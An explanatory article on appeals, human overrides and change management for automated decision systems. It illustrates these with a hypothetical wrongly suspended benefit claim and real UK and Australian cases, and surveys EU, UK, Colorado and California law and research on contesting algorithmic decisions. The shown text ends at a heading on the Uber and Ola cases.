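# Appeals, human override and change management for deployed AI systems

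## What are appeals, overrides and change management?

Appeals, overrides and change management are three ways of correcting an AI system that an organisation already uses. An appeal is a request by the affected person for the organisation to review a decision and change it if it is wrong. An override is a decision by an authorised member of staff to set aside the system's output in a particular case. Change management is the procedure for proposing, testing, approving, releasing, monitoring and recording changes to the system itself. A council that checks benefit claims needs all three. So does an insurer that refuses claims, a platform that removes posts, an employer that sorts job applications, or an AI company that alters a model while customers are using it.

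A deployed AI system usually involves two organisations, a provider that develops and supplies it and a deployer that uses it in its own work. A company that runs its own model is both. The deployer tends to receive the complaints while the provider holds the code, so a correction often involves both organisations. An automated decision is a decision about a person that a system makes or largely determines, including many that a clerk signs.

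### One wrong flag

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates where each mechanism applies. The office pays housing support to 40,000 households and uses a model bought from a software company. Every month, the model uses payroll, tax and address records to give each claim a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the claimant no longer qualifies. Claims that score above 0.8 go onto a list for suspension, and a caseworker confirms or dismisses each entry.

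Ruth, one of the claimants, works part time in a care home. In March a new company buys the home and takes over its payroll, and for one month the old employer and the new one both report her wages. The error then travels:

1. The payroll records now give Ruth two jobs and twice her real income.
2. The model scores her claim at 0.91 and flags it as "possible undeclared income".
3. The caseworker has the score and the label on screen, without the two payroll entries behind them, and confirms the flag on Wednesday.
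4. The office suspends her payment from Friday.
5. Ruth gets a letter on Saturday, which gives her 30 days to prove what she earns.

Ruth can appeal. She sends in her payslips, and an official who had no part in the suspension compares them with the payroll entries. The office then restores the payment and pays the arrears. This corrects her case, but her rent fell due before the money arrived.

The caseworker could have spared her all of this by dismissing the flag on Wednesday. They would have needed a few minutes to look at the payroll entries and the authority to disagree with the model. They would also have needed some independence of mind, because people who check a system's answers tend to accept them (automation bias).

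The office manager has a blunter tool, a stop control, which halts the system or one of its functions. She can turn off the suspensions and have her staff go back to checking claims by hand, which is the office's fallback, the process that takes over when a system stops. Turning off the suspensions protects everyone the model would have wrongly flagged next week, but it also means that people who really have stopped qualifying keep getting paid. It doesn't undo earlier suspensions, so Ruth's payment stays suspended until somebody restores it.

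The maintainer, who may work for the provider rather than the office, can change the model or its input data. If the software merged payroll entries that show the same wages for the same person in the same month, this error would not happen again, but that change would not put any money in Ruth's account.

### Why one mechanism cannot do the work of another

Suppose thirty of Ruth's colleagues also receive housing support, and the model flags them all for the same reason. Ruth and four of them appeal and win. The office has corrected five of the thirty-one cases, and twenty-six households remain without their money. Even if the office makes appeals quicker and easier, the model will repeat the mistake the next time a care home is taken over.

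Even a very good change procedure probably wouldn't make appeals unnecessary. A maintainer can only repair a fault that somebody has noticed, and some wrong decisions happen without any particular fault, because nobody foresaw the claimant's situation. The Biden White House argued in a blueprint for automated systems, since archived, that there will be situations in which a system fails, however rigorously people test it.

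The mechanisms also inform one another. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists appeals among the sources of feedback that help staff to find blind spots, detect patterns of harm across groups and decide what to recalibrate first. In Ruth's office, this works only if somebody records why each appeal succeeded. The maintainer can quickly find the fault if he sees "duplicate payroll entry" five times in a month, always from one employer, but not if the only reason recorded is "decision changed".

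The office must still find the other twenty-six, and for that it needs a record of the model version, meaning the identified state of the model together with the prompt, data, thresholds and tools that shape its output. Suppose the provider released version 4.2 on 1 March without a step that had merged duplicate entries. If the office logged which version scored each claim, and on what data, it can find every claim that 4.2 flagged with two employers and identical wages, and restore those payments. Otherwise it has to wait for people to appeal. Under the White House blueprint, when a reviewer overturns a decision, the organisation should enter the new one throughout the system, undo the effects of the old one, and put safeguards in place against the same error.

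The version record also helps the office judge whether a rollback, a return to an earlier version, would help. Going back to 4.1 would fix a fault that arrived with 4.2, but would also undo whatever else 4.2 improved. It would not fix drift, which is a fall in performance because the cases a system meets have changed since its makers built or tested it. If 4.1 never merged duplicates either, and errors rose because investors bought up care homes across the region that spring, both versions will fail in the same way.

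### Two real benefits systems

Something close to Ruth's case happened in Britain in 2025. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays Child Benefit, used Home Office air travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The scheme matched data without a learned model, but the steps from record to suspension were much the same. The travel data record an intention to fly, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. The Detail reported in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* that the scheme affected one family whose child had had a seizure at the departure gate.

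In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff removed some of these errors beforehand. They checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, and dropped 12% of the matches as a result, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026). HMRC removed the check from the early stage for the wider rollout in August 2025. The government told the UK Parliament (2025) that the aim was to streamline the process. HMRC told the auditors that staffing was a key reason, because temporary workers had replaced the experienced staff and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for them to do at the start.

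HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments when it opened each one. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the cases HMRC investigated proved ineligible. Another 59% proved eligible or were dropped once HMRC checked the payroll records. In the pilot, 54% of cases proved ineligible, but the comparison is rough because the process had changed.

HMRC changed the steps around the match without a formal risk assessment, and the change removed what amounted to an override. Claimants then had to prove their eligibility one by one, in many cases by answering a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It also ran a simpler version of the payroll check on the suspended claims, which let it restore some payments automatically. It told the auditors that about 40% of eligible claimants had their payments restored this way by mid-November.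 Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove eligibility before it suspends any payments, so they can challenge the match before they lose money.

In April 2022, an amendment to Australian law let officials choose whether to cut or cancel the income support of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations. The law had previously given them no choice. Nobody updated the computer system to match, so it went on cancelling payments automatically, without regard to the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that 964 people lost their payments as a result. Quality checks at both agencies involved missed the error.

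The responsible department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, but another 45 people then lost payments under a separate provision, which it did not pause until September. No official decided whether to cancel a payment, so no one had a chance to override the system. A job seeker was also unlikely to know that they could appeal because the software was two years behind the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman told the agencies to plan for errors on this scale, and to consider remedies for everyone affected at once as well as case by case.

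### Where the mechanisms come from

Appeals come from administrative due process, the principle that a public authority must give people notice of what it intends to do to them and a chance to be heard. Overrides and stop controls come from industrial safety, where an operator stands by to take over an automated plant. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the awkwardness of that job, in which designers install automation because it does the work better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Change management comes from software operations, where engineers number each release, test it before it reaches users and keep the previous one available. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, was an early attempt to adapt safeguards like these to automated decisions.

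Citron's worst example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer, based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. It stayed in place for about two years after newspapers reported it. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors, a kind of override that leaves false records.

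Citron's argument for going beyond individual hearings rests on cost. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure to give a person by weighing the expense of an extra safeguard against its likely benefit. Paying an expert to examine a computer system in detail for one hearing looks too expensive under that test, even if the fault the expert finds affects thousands of other cases. Citron wanted courts to count those other cases. She also wanted agencies to do more of the checking themselves. Their systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every small decision, and independent policy experts should write hypothetical cases to run through the software before launch, during implementation and every time a policy changes. Her audit trail suits systems whose rules programmers wrote out one by one. A learned model has no such list of rules,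 so reviewers have to rely more on the version record and the logged data.

### Decisions, recommendations and agents

How far each mechanism can be used depends on what happens to the system's output. In a fully automated decision, the output takes effect without human review. American schools, for example, enrol children for free lunches by matching pupils' names with those of families on certain benefits. No caseworker checks the matches, so nobody can override a wrong one, and correction depends on appeals and on changes to the system. Sometimes the decision is hard to see. Citron describes an online benefits form in Florida that in 2005 had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Staff could not override the form, because it was the only way to apply.

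In Ruth's office, the model recommends a decision and a caseworker makes it. In practice, this can differ less from an autonomous system than it appears to. Citron notes that eligibility workers in Colorado, Texas and California reviewed and finalised what their systems produced, yet vast numbers of decisions were still wrong. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. Some systems give recommendations directly to the public, through websites that tell people which services they may qualify for. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify may never apply, so there is no decision to appeal.

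An AI agent carries out a series of actions in other software to reach a goal, often without a person approving each one. If an agent replaced the model in Ruth's office, it might stop her payment, write to her landlord and enter a debt in the ledger within a minute, before the caseworker had a chance to step in. Stopping the agent partway may leave the payment halted and the letter to Ruth unsent. A successful appeal has to correct the ledger and what the landlord was told, as well as the payment. An office that uses agents therefore has to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and log every action in every system the agent touches so that it knows what to undo.

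## When does the law require human review of an automated decision?

No single law covers every automated decision, so whether Ruth could insist on human review of her suspension would depend on where she lived, who stopped her payment and how much the caseworker had done beforehand. Several laws apply only to decisions made entirely by a machine, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by having an employee sign each decision. Others apply whenever a system's output influenced the decision, or to whole categories of system, such as those that assess benefit claims.

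### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions about a person "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

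Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the lawyer Anna Levitina explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) that it operates as a general ban. An organisation must have someone review the automated result before it becomes a decision, unless the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the person affected has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Where a national law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights may differ from a borrower's.

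In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider information besides the system's output. If an employee routinely applies the output without any real influence on the outcome, the decision is still legally automated, even if the employee signs it. The same standard applies to someone who reviews a decision later at the affected person's request.

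The organisation is the first to judge whether its own reviewers do enough. If it concludes that they do, it may decide that Article 22 doesn't apply and tell people nothing about the automation. Levitina points out that people who don't know about a system can hardly discover that the review was a formality. She recommends that organisations always disclose automation and how much the human contributed. She also notes that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for reviewers, and that the people affected have no say in who reviews their case.

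### When a score counts as the decision

Credit scoring exposed another gap, because one company calculates the score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a customer with a poor SCHUFA score, and the customer asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

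The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The German court that referred the case had also found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted, the customer could not have obtained an explanation of the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. Under the ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

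The judges did not set a threshold for "strongly". A bank that turns down nearly everyone below a cut-off plainly meets the test, but a bank that weighs the score against an interview and three years of accounts may not. The case also concerned contracts, so it is less certain how the ruling applies to, say, a fraud score that a company sells to a benefits agency, though the worry about a gap in protection seems just as strong there.

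A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), settled much of what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an account of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could use it to find a mistake. The Court suggested that the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Ruth, for example, might be told in one sentence that the model would not have flagged her claim if she had one employer on record instead of two.

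Companies often answer such requests by citing trade secrets. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't set a blanket rule against disclosure.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would list the conditions under which an organisation may automate decisions, instead of prohibiting automation with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to let organisations treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision, which would have made it much easier for a lender to automate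 loan refusals.

The change has not passed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left it out. The Council, which represents those states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Neither that summary nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) lists any amendment to Article 22. Talks on the final law can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, so the 2018 rule remains in force for now.

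### The AI Act

By contrast, the main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. They include those listed in Annex III, such as systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, and many that employers use to recruit or dismiss staff. Ruth's office would have these duties even if a caseworker made the final decision.

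Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

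Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from most kinds of Annex III system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of the three articles gives the person a right to a new decision. Ruth could learn why the office stopped her payment, but she would need the GDPR or the ordinary benefits appeal to get it back.

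Most of these duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the high-risk duties, as reported in InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include the benefits and employment systems in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Lawmakers wanted the technical standards to be ready first. The legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) notes that the duty to inform people under Article 26 also gets a fixed date.

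The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Commission's proposal postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and on that basis it has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them, Article 6, is in the postponed part. A deployer can therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 covers nothing before then. The affected person can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article by name. Claimants would be unwise to depend on Article 86 before December 2027.

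### Platform workers

Couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app have stronger protection on paper against automated decisions than anyone else in the EU. Under the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss it with them.

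The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it no longer can. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Article 22 does not connect individual appeals to change management in this way. The people who oversee the system are also protected from dismissal for overriding it.

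Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A courier generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so couriers in a country that missed the deadline have to wait for national legislation before they can use these rights. The directive doesn't cover people who only post or shop on a platform. They can challenge the removal of their posts under the Digital Services Act.

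### The United Kingdom after 2025

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one in which no person had any meaningful involvement. The EU guidelines use a similar test, but Parliament put it in the legislation. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

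The larger change is that the ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law before it automates. A British lender can refuse applicants automatically and offer a review afterwards. It must inform them about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and allow them to contest the result.

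The British safeguards therefore come later than the European default. The delay probably matters little to somebody who wants a credit card and can wait a few weeks, but a later review may come too late for somebody whose rent depends on the decision, as it did for Ruth.

### Colorado

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22 for private companies, although federal agencies must follow a White House memorandum, M-25-21, on their own high-impact AI. Colorado's 2024 act came closest to a comprehensive state law, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

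The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a broader trigger than the GDPR because it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers systems whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

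If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must, within 30 days, describe the decision in plain language and explain the system's part in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version number and data sources, correct factual errors, and request meaningful human review. For the review to count as meaningful, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and know the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also look at the relevant primary evidence and not default to that output.

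However, the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. An employer that rejects 200,000 applicants a year could argue that it can't afford to review them all. Citron found a similar cost problem in American due process law. The act also sets no time limit for completing a review. The person can correct the data but has no right to have a score or prediction corrected.

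The person also cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. For 2026–27, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the department will have to choose its cases carefully.

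In the autumn, officials were still working out what "materially influence" means. One of the two tests they considered would presume influence if the decision-maker saw the output and the outcome matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). An employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the manager had recorded an independent judgement before looking at the score. That seems a good test because it depends on the order of events, which a log can record. The department scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October, and the act requires it to adopt final rules by 1 January.

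### California

California has two sets of rules. The older set comes from the state's privacy agency, and businesses that already automate significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. These rules cover decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing that are made without meaningful human involvement, and mostly affect mid-size and large for-profit employers, as the law firm Littler notes. The agency narrowed its definition of the technology after businesses complained that an earlier draft might cover spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

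Under these rules a business must explain the system before using it and say how it would make decisions about people who opt out. It must generally let people opt out, but an account in the National Law Review, written before the rules were final, describes an exception for businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Many large employers will probably prefer to offer appeals, because only people who object to the result will use them, while allowing opt-outs requires a second process for everyone who opts out.

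The newer law, Senate Bill 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), covers discipline and dismissal. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the output if that person can't. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over it.

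A weakness of the text published in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) is that the human may corroborate the output with the same data the system used, instead of other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. Suppose a faulty scanner records that a warehouse worker packed 40 boxes instead of 90. A manager who checks the low productivity score against the scanner data will find that they agree. To detect the error, the manager would have to count the boxes or speak to the worker, which the law allows but does not require.

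Employees must receive written notice of the system's role along with the decision, and can ask for a description of their own data. The notice must name a person to contact, but the law gives the employee no right to a second decision. Earlier versions of the bill also covered gig workers who lose access to an app, and one would have let workers sue, but lawmakers removed both provisions. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

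Once someone shows that the employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without records of who checked what will find this difficult.

### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | What the person gets | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human review beforehand, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a chance to contest afterwards | Normally one month to answer a request | Data protection authorities, courts |
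| AI Act, Article 86 (August 2026 or December 2027, depending on the reading) | Harmful decision based on most kinds of Annex III system | Explanation only | None fixed | National market surveillance authorities |
| Platform Work Directive (national laws due 2 December 2026) | Automated or system-supported decision about a platform worker | Human decision on suspension or termination; reasons; review | Two weeks to answer a review request | National labour and data protection authorities |
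| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (since February 2026) | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest | None fixed in these articles | UK data protection regulator |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (1 January 2027) | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, data correction, human review if commercially reasonable | 30 days for the notice; none for the review | Attorney general |
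| California privacy rules (1 January 2027) | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal | Notice before use | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| California SB 947 (1 July 2027) | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on system output | Human corroboration beforehand, notice, description of data | Notice with the decision | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |

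### Ruth's suspension under two of these laws

Suppose first that Ruth's office is in an EU country. The suspension has a legal effect, so the outcome under Article 22 depends on whether the caseworker was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the 2017 guidelines, they probably weren't, because they saw only a score and a label and confirmed the flag without looking at the payroll entries. That would make the decision solely automated, though the office could argue that a person decided because the caseworker could dismiss flags.

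The office then needs an exception. It has no contract with Ruth that requires the model, and her consent would be doubtful because she depends on the money, so it needs a national law that authorises automated suspensions and protects claimants. If no such law exists, the suspension was illegal from the start; otherwise, her right to a review depends on what the law provides. Either way, she can ask for an explanation of the result under *Dun & Bradstreet*, but the office normally has a month to reply, and her rent will be overdue by then.

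If the caseworker had opened the payroll entries, misread them and signed, Article 22 would not apply, because a person would have made the decision, though wrongly. Ruth would have to rely on the ordinary benefits appeal.

If the office were in Colorado and suspended her benefits in March 2027, the act would apply, because public benefits are on its list and the score influenced the outcome by putting her claim in front of the caseworker. She could learn that version 4.2 had flagged her, correct the duplicate entry, and ask for a reviewer who would have to look at the payroll records, which is almost exactly the help she needs.

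Ruth would probably get none of it. The act applies to deployers "doing business in Colorado", and Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's law department wrote in October 2026 that it does not cover state and local governments. The department only encourages them to comply. Even if a private contractor made the decisions, it could argue that a flag for "possible undeclared income" falls under the act's exclusion for fraud prevention. She would have to rely on the older due process rules for public benefits, which would still let her ask for a hearing.

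## What must an appeal contain to correct a wrong decision?

Ruth has 30 days to prove what she earns, which is a kind of appeal, but it leaves her to find the office's mistake. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people will accept automated authority only if they can get a credible second look. For Abiri, this requires accessible ways to challenge a decision, impartial reviewers who can see the relevant material, published timelines, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Ruth would also need a few other things, starting with the letter.

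### Notice

The office first has to tell Ruth that a system flagged her claim, and why. If the letter says only that an officer has reviewed her entitlement, she will reasonably assume that somebody looked at her wages and found a problem. She may search her bank statements for income she forgot to declare, when the mistake is in a payroll record she has never seen.

The letter should also name the body that can change the decision. Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that people can't meaningfully contest government action if they can't understand it or tell who is responsible for it. The error in Ruth's case passed through a payroll record, a software company's model and a caseworker's screen, so she could easily spend her 30 days writing to the wrong organisation.

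Some automated decisions produce no notice to the person affected. In a 2026 collective claim on the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak, the claimant alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human involvement. A driver who doesn't get a trip may never learn that the system considered him for it, so he has nothing to appeal.

### Recourse and contesting

The reasons given for a decision can offer recourse, by telling a person what to change to get a better result next time, or help the person contest the decision, by showing that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that recourse assumes the decision was correct, while contesting starts from the suspicion that it wasn't. Huang and Grote add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) that contesting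 is adversarial, because an organisation may lose trust or face liability if the person finds an error.

Researchers have worked much more on recourse. Their standard tool is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. The EU's Court of Justice also suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, so she can look for one. But if she had already done two internships and the system had recorded only one, she would conclude from the explanation that she needs a third and would not learn that her record was wrong.

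The same kind of explanation could harm Ruth. Suppose the office tells her, truthfully, that the model would not have flagged her if her monthly income had been £700 lower. She might ask the care home for fewer shifts, giving up wages because the model had counted them twice. An explanation that mentioned the second employer would be equally true and far more useful.

Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and software usually reports one that needs only a small change. Huang and Grote see no reason why that counterfactual should expose a mistake. An organisation that wants to avoid challenges could also choose to report the least revealing one.

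Counterfactuals most clearly help people contest a decision in cases of discrimination. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she may need nothing else to demand a review. However, a model might treat white women and black men fairly and still reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, so somebody has to test the characteristics in combination as well as separately. This takes three tests in total for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

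Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. They compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about habits the patient would not have thought to mention. The number of questions has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. But a limit makes it more likely that the person will run out of questions before finding the error.

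### How much an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations, and offer proofs to support their view. Suppose Ruth learns that the model would not have flagged a claimant with almost the same record who earned £5 a month less. If the two claimants should get the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be that it didn't flag the other claimant too. Sometimes similar people should also get different answers, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old.

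They reach much the same conclusion about two other common methods. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, to show which way each factor pushes the score. If the formula fits well and shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, some of the model's estimates near that case are probably wrong, but the refusal may still be right. Anchors looks for a small set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce the decision in similar cases. An applicant might reasonably think those facts justify the opposite decision, but even if she is right, this shows only that the model decides some similar case wrongly. Almost every model makes some errors, so a bank could concede all of this and still refuse the loan.

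The two papers disagree less than it appears, because they apply different standards to an explanation. Huang and Grote ask only whether it gives enough reason to open a review. Freiesleben and colleagues, who leave discrimination aside, ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. An appeals desk should probably apply the lower standard when it decides which cases to look at. The proof of the error is in Ruth's file, so she can't be expected to provide it before anyone opens the file.

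Abiri gives a separate argument for short, plain-language letters of reasons, citing research that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they understand them. That helps when the decision is right, but a clear and courteous letter might also persuade Ruth not to appeal a wrong one.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Both papers recommend showing people their own data, which is simpler than explaining the model. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income. The figures might be out of date, or a clerk might have mistyped one. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to state a limit that Aisha knew she already met. If the bank sends her the figures on file, she can check them herself.

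Ruth could find the error in about a minute if she saw the two payroll entries. Without them, she can send payslips from the care home, but she can't explain why the office thinks she earns twice as much as she does. A reviewer might even suspect that she has left out a second job.

In Freiesleben and colleagues' formal account, the model estimates a probability p̂(x̃) from the recorded data x̃, and the office acts if this is above a threshold τ, which is 0.8 in Ruth's case. If she can prove that her true data are x, and p̂(x) is below 0.8, she has grounds to overturn the decision. Her recorded data scored 0.91, but suppose the score falls to 0.15 when the data are corrected to show a single employer. The office can hardly dismiss the new score without casting doubt on the model it used to suspend her. The paper therefore proposes letting people rerun the model on a limited number of corrected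 inputs.

New facts can also overturn a decision when every recorded figure is correct. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce dated drafts of the essay. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern the model learned doesn't fit him. An appeal form that accepted only corrections to existing data would not let him report the disorder.

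The most unusual proposal from Freiesleben and colleagues concerns the arbitrary choices developers make when they train a model. Because of these choices, two models that perform equally well overall can disagree about one person. Suppose the provider trained 100 such models and 30 of them would not flag Ruth. Those 30 are wrong if she should be on the list, and the other 70 are wrong if she shouldn't, so at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. In general, the probability of error is at least min{P(flag), P(no flag)}, and the office has no particular reason to think its own model is one of the correct ones.

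A split like this seems a good reason to open a review, but it doesn't show which side is right. Looking for splits would probably also miss Ruth's error, because all 100 models would receive data listing two employers and most would flag her. The proof assumes that the recorded data are correct, so the reviewer should check the data first.

These proposals cost money, and some could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't give people what they need to contest a decision, perhaps it shouldn't automate that decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. Neither paper tests its proposals on people making real appeals, so it is hard to say how many would benefit. Showing people their data is probably the cheapest proposal, and it would have been enough for Ruth.

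### Filing the appeal and keeping the payment

Ruth should be able to appeal by phone, online or on paper. It should be enough for her to say that she has one job and send a photograph of a payslip. She shouldn't have to name a legal ground, or answer 70 questions as HMRC's claimants did. People with strong cases may also give up on a difficult form. Ruth might give up because she works nights, and the office would then count her suspension as unchallenged, which could look like evidence that the model was right.

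The office should also keep paying Ruth until it decides the appeal, so that she doesn't fall behind on her rent. Some of the people it pays during an appeal will no longer qualify, and it may not recover all of that money. For housing support, that risk seems worth taking, because the office can collect an overpayment in instalments but can't easily reverse an eviction. Continuing to pay also gives the office a reason to decide quickly, since the office, rather than Ruth, bears the cost of a delay.

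Keeping things as they are during an appeal is harder to justify when it could put somebody else in danger. A ride-hailing company has to suspend a driver while it investigates a passenger's report of assault, but it can reduce the harm to an innocent driver by reviewing the suspension within a day or two.

### The reviewer, and the Uber and Ola cases

The reviewer should have had no part in the original decision, and must be able to see the evidence and change the result. If the office sends Ruth's payslips to the caseworker who confirmed the flag, that caseworker has to admit a mistake to reverse the decision. A colleague who sees only the score and the label has little reason to disagree. The reviewer also needs the authority to restore the payment, because otherwise they can only recommend it.

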